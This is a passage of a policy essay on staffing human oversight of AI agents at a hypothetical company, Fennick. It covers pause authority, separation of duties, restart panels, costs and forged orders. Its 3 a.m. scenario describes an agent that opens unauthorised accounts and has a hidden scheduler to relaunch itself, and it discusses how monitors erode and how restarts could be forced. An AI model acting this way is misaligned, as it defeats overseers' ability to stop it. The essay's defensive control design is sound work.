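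No law protects Fennick's duty officer, so the board should write her power to pause into company policy. Otherwise an incident lead could withdraw it during an argument. FEMA's safety officer may investigate accidents as well as stop unsafe work, but at Fennick the auditor should review the duty officer's pauses so that she doesn't judge her own decisions.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guide to incident response, supports naming the role in advance. According to the guide, most policies specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and it recommends giving people the authority their duties require. It leaves each organisation to choose the roles, and mentions that leadership may keep the decision to shut down a critical service. Fennick's leadership had roughly kept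 that decision for itself when Joel spent half an hour phoning a sleeping director. Under the proposal, leadership sets the written limits on pauses and an incident lead decides on wider stops, but no executive has to approve a pause.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, built a model of a generic AI developer from public safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, then looked for powers that nobody held. They found an executive who could authorise an AI model's temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody named as having the power to cut that use back. The documents also described a power to pause, restrict or reroute a model without saying who had it.

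That finding concerns only what companies publish, so the post may well exist inside them. Carlucci and colleagues recommend more disclosure and analysis but do not say who should fill the gap. Their hazard analysis does suggest avoiding slow decision procedures. In one scenario, the right person recognises the danger, but the order to kill the agent comes too late because the company's procedure took too long.

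### A job description for the duty officer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a template that asks for each overseer's abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions. For Marta, whom Fennick has promoted to duty officer, the entries might be:

- Abilities: she can read network records, knows what normal invoice work looks like, and has paused a test agent within the past month.
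- Authority: she may pause any agent without asking.
- Responsibilities: she answers severe alerts within five minutes, pauses the agent if she can't rule out danger in another ten, and stays in charge until an incident lead takes over.
- Intentions: she puts the hospital's data ahead of keeping the agent online, and her bonus doesn't depend on uptime.

The last entry is easy to skip and probably matters most.

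Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four uses of AI. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Fennick should therefore have one duty officer per shift instead of two equals. The template's tables don't cover who stands in for an overseer or which roles the same person must not hold, so Fennick has to add both.

### Roles that one person may not combine

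The duty officer, incident lead and executing engineer run the response, and one person may do two of those jobs on a quiet night. The verifier, panel members, bypass custodian and auditor check the response, and none of them may hold any other role in the same incident.

| Role | Reports to | Deputy | Most dangerous combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty officer | Head of security | A trained incident lead | With bypass custodian: could silence a monitor and ignore what it would have shown |
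| Incident lead | Chief operating officer | A lead from another department | With panel member: could declare her own response a success |
| Executing engineer | Head of engineering | The second engineer on call | With verifier: could certify his own stop |
| Independent verifier | Risk officer | Another security analyst | With panel member: would supply the evidence and vote on it |
| Restart panel | Board's risk committee | One reserve for each member | With bypass custodian: could help restart an agent that nobody was monitoring |
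| Bypass custodian | Head of compliance | A compliance colleague | With executing engineer: could approve his own maintenance |
| Auditor | Board's audit committee | A colleague at the same outside firm | With anyone who grants access: could hide a misuse of it |

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* directly supports the auditor's row by saying that people who administer access should not also administer the audit. It gives less help on the other rows, because its control on separation of duties requires organisations to document which duties need separating but leaves them to fill in the list. It also says that conflicts can span several systems. An engineer might have permissions in Fennick's software and in its cloud account that are harmless separately but together let him restart an agent unnoticed, so Fennick has to check both at once.

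Separation of duties must also apply to deputies. If Lena, the verifier, is ill and the only person who can replace her is Joel, the company has nobody to verify Joel's work. Each role therefore needs enough trained people to satisfy a resiliency policy, not counting anyone whose other duties conflict with it.

NIST is adapting its controls to AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes planned versions for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST renamed the project this October, according to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, and the previous listed update was a discussion draft from January. For now, Fennick would have to do much of the adapting itself.

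### The panel, the custodian and the auditor

The restart panel consists of Omar, the risk officer, an engineer from another product and an outsider whom the board appoints. Any two can approve a routine restart. If the duty officer, the verifier or a panel member objects, the outsider must be one of the two who approve.

This division of roles borrows from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research about models that companies use internally. It proposes an internal team that tests a model, applies restrictions and writes a report, and a separate board that reads the team's report and decides whether staff may use the model. It favours outsiders on the board because employees have more conflicts of interest. At Fennick, Lena writes the report and the panel decides.

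Stix and colleagues give the team and the board duties for approving and supervising a model's use. The board can review usage daily and have software lock out people who break the rules, but the listed duties don't include an emergency stop.

NIST suggests rotating people through two-person duties to make collusion harder. Fennick could train six panel members, two of each kind, and choose three each month.

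The bypass custodian keeps a list of every suspended monitor, with the reason for each suspension and when it ends. NIST has a comparable control for overriding access rules in an emergency. It limits the override to conditions and roles the organisation has defined, and it requires an audit record.

Carlucci and colleagues give a reason to make this somebody's permanent job. They describe how safeguards can weaken together without any of them failing: exceptions accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that haven't caught anything, and reviewers get more work but no more time. Each change is reasonable, and most come from the same pressure for productivity. They also point out that upgrading a model leaves the monitors calibrated to the old model. The custodian should treat every upgrade as a bypass that lasts until someone has retested the monitors.

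These patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm them. They derived the patterns from public documents, using a language model to suggest candidates. Fennick's auditor could provide some operational data by reporting how long staff took to act on each alert, how many monitoring exceptions are open, and how old those exceptions are.

### An agent incident at 3 a.m.

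At 3:10 Marta sees that an agent has opened eleven file-sharing accounts, as on the first Sunday.

1. By 3:12 she has paused it. The software pages Priya, the incident lead, along with Joel and Lena.
2. Joel shuts down the agent's server. His checklist includes the customer's own cloud account, where he finds a scheduler set to start a new copy. He rings the hospital's administrator, whose number is now in the contract, and the administrator disables it.
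3. Priya decides at 3:40 that only one agent is involved and that the hospital can keep its other services.
4. Lena looks for traffic in the network logs and the hospital's cloud records. She checks again at 10:00, after Joel has removed a temporary network block.
5. At 11:00 the panel members read Lena's report and write down provisional decisions before they look at the agent's explanation. They keep it off until Joel has fixed the fault.

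The pause takes two minutes, against 32 for the order to stop on the original night.

But the agent chose the passwords for the eleven accounts, so suspending Fennick's credentials doesn't close them. Any files the agent uploaded are still there, and another copy of it could still log in. Fennick has to ask the file-sharing company for help, which may not answer at night. None of these steps would have begun if Marta and the monitors had missed the accounts.

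### An executive who wants the system back

The paused agent belongs to Fennick's largest customer, and the head of sales wants it running by lunchtime. He phones the duty officer, who has no power to restart it, and then asks Joel to launch a new copy under another name. Fennick's software ties the restriction to the customer and the task, so the copy needs the panel's approval too.

He goes to the chief executive, who pressures Omar and the panel's engineer. Lena has objected that the fault is still there, so the outsider has to be one of the two approvers, and the outsider refuses. The chief executive can't replace a panel member while the incident is open, so the agent stays off until Joel repairs it.

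The design is weaker over a longer period. Stix and colleagues note that an outside board is only as strong as its protection from people who can disband or overrule it, and give OpenAI's previous board as an example. Fennick's directors could abolish the panel next month, or keep it and cut the night shift from the budget, which would attract less attention. The auditor would report either change, but to the same directors. At that point, only a regulator, a customer with a strong contract or a public resignation is likely to make a difference.

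### An employee who stops the system out of malice

A duty officer who has lost a promotion pauses the agents of all forty hospital groups at 5 p.m. on the last working day of the month. After the third pause, the software pages Priya but doesn't block the remaining pauses, because pauses made during a real outbreak could look the same.

Priya finds no alerts that would justify the pauses. She brings in another duty officer before removing the first one's access. This order prevents an executive from using the same procedure to leave the post empty. Lena finds nothing wrong with the agents, and the panel approves a restart within two hours. If each customer loses $1,000 an hour, the sabotage costs $80,000.

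A more patient saboteur would have a better chance if he waited for real alerts and paused slightly more than necessary each time, because Fennick's promise not to punish honest pauses would protect him. The auditor could compare his record with his colleagues', but a high number of pauses might also mean that he is the only one paying attention. Fennick probably has to accept some loss from unnecessary pauses if it lets people act alone.

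### A forged order

Joel gets a call in Priya's voice telling him to restart the hospital's agent. The software won't restart anything until two panel members approve it with hardware keys, so he doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real. He calls Priya on her directory number, learns that she didn't call him, and tells the duty officer that someone is impersonating staff.

If the caller asks for a stop instead, Joel pauses the agent before checking, and a criminal might want that interruption. Hospital staff then process urgent invoices by hand, and a clerk in a hurry may be easier to fool with a false invoice than the agent was. The hospital should keep its normal payment checks during a pause, even if this makes the queue longer.

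A forged message is harder to catch when it doesn't order anything. Suppose Lena receives a note from "Priya" saying that the incident is over and she can go to bed. If she goes, no software stops her, and her second check never happens. Fennick can require the panel's signed decision to close an incident, so that a missing report from Lena delays the restart. But if a copy of the agent is still running somewhere, it would go unchecked for the rest of the night.

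### What the design costs

A week has 168 hours. An employee on a 40-hour contract who spends about eight weeks a year on holiday, illness and training is available for roughly 34 hours in an average week, so one seat staffed around the clock needs

168 / 34 ≈ 4.9, or about five people.

Five duty officers are barely enough to staff the seat around the clock. If one resigns, the other four cover 136 hours a week, and the seat is empty for the remaining 32 unless somebody works overtime. Trained incident leads therefore serve as the duty officers' deputies.

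The other responders can be on call at home. Assume an employee costs $200,000 a year and Fennick pays $1,000 a week for each on-call role.

| Item | People | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty officer, awake at all hours | 5 full-time | $1,000,000 |
| Incident lead, engineer and verifier, on call | 12 existing staff, four for each role | $156,000 |
| Restart panel and bypass custodian, half a salary in total | 8, including reserves and outsiders | $100,000 |
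| Outsiders' fees and the audit | An outside firm | $150,000 |
| Total | About 25, plus the audit firm | About $1.4 million |

This comes to about $35,000 a year for each hospital group. The awake seat is about 70 per cent of the total. Having the lead, engineer and verifier awake all night too would take 20 people and $4 million for the four seats, and would save perhaps ten minutes on the steps after the pause. Fennick should spend the money on better detection first.

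### Sharing and contracting out

A company of five is too small to staff all these roles separately. When it combines roles or hires someone else to fill them, it gives up some independence. Ghanem points to IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, which divides independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. Roughly, a checker should have separate methods, a separate boss and a separate budget.

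| Arrangement for a small company | What it saves | Independence it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person is duty officer and engineer | An on-call rota | Little, as long as someone else verifies the stop |
| A security firm watches at night and may pause | Most of the awake seat | Financial, since the firm wants to renew its contract; technical, if it uses the company's own dashboard |
| The customer's cloud administrator verifies the stop | A verifier's rota | Financial, since the customer wants its agent back |
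| Another small AI company lends a restart approver | An outsider's fee | Some of all three, since each firm may go easy on the other |
| The founder is bypass custodian | Part of a salary | Managerial, since the founder is everyone's boss |

Combining the duty officer and engineer roles is the safest of these savings. Making the founder the custodian is the worst, because a founder under pressure from a customer could suspend the monitor, and only the founder's employees would notice.

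The security firm is the most useful purchase. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the contract define what the firm may do on the company's behalf, including whether it may deactivate a service immediately. They also warn that the firm brings its own risk of malicious insiders. A control in NIST's catalogue bars outsiders from privileged access but counts contractors as insiders, so a company that follows it should vet the firm's night staff as it would its own.

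If ten companies share one of the firm's seats, each pays for half a person, or $100,000 a year. The arrangement works while their emergencies come at different times, but if all ten use the same model, one fault could set off ten alarms at once. An officer who needs six minutes for each would reach the last company after 54 minutes, longer than Joel waited for the director. The contract should let the officer pause every affected agent first and investigate afterwards.

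A separate company may not provide independent judgement either. Ghanem argues that two organisations can satisfy all three tests and still share blind spots because they use the same AI model. A small company should ask the firm which model it uses to process the company's alerts.

### Do seven roles slow the response?

Having seven roles should not slow a shutdown, because in this design only one person has to act before the agent is off. The software pages the incident lead, engineer and verifier at the same time, and the panel, custodian and auditor do nothing until the danger has passed.

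The objection is stronger for wider stops, which require two people. If the lead and her deputy each independently have a 90 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, there is a 1 per cent chance that neither does. The duty officer may then act alone to cut off the customer, and the software records this as an override for the auditor to review.

Extra roles also mean extra handovers, and people lose information at each one. In another scenario that Carlucci and colleagues describe, somebody has the relevant signal, but it stalls before it reaches the person who could act. Fennick can reduce this loss by keeping one running log that every responder reads, but it should also time its drills. If a single engineer consistently contains a test incident faster than the full team does, the company should merge some of the three response roles. Merging the checking roles would save money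 but no time, because they don't cause that delay.

### Does publishing the roles help attackers?

If a company publishes that its duty officer can pause an agent alone, attackers learn whom to deceive. For metrics that could reveal security weaknesses, Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving the public summaries or redacted figures and giving an auditor the full operational data under confidentiality.

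Fennick could apply the same split to its roles. It would publish the powers, the forbidden combinations and the quorum size, so customers could see whether the head of sales could restart an agent. It would give the names, rota, phone numbers, alert thresholds and known gaps in monitoring only to the auditor.

This doesn't remove the danger. Staff list their job titles on networking sites, and former employees remember who was on the panel. A colleague can also pass on the names, as in the Brink's-Mat robbery. Fennick should assume that a determined attacker knows the rota and rely on hardware keys and approvers in different places to protect the restart.
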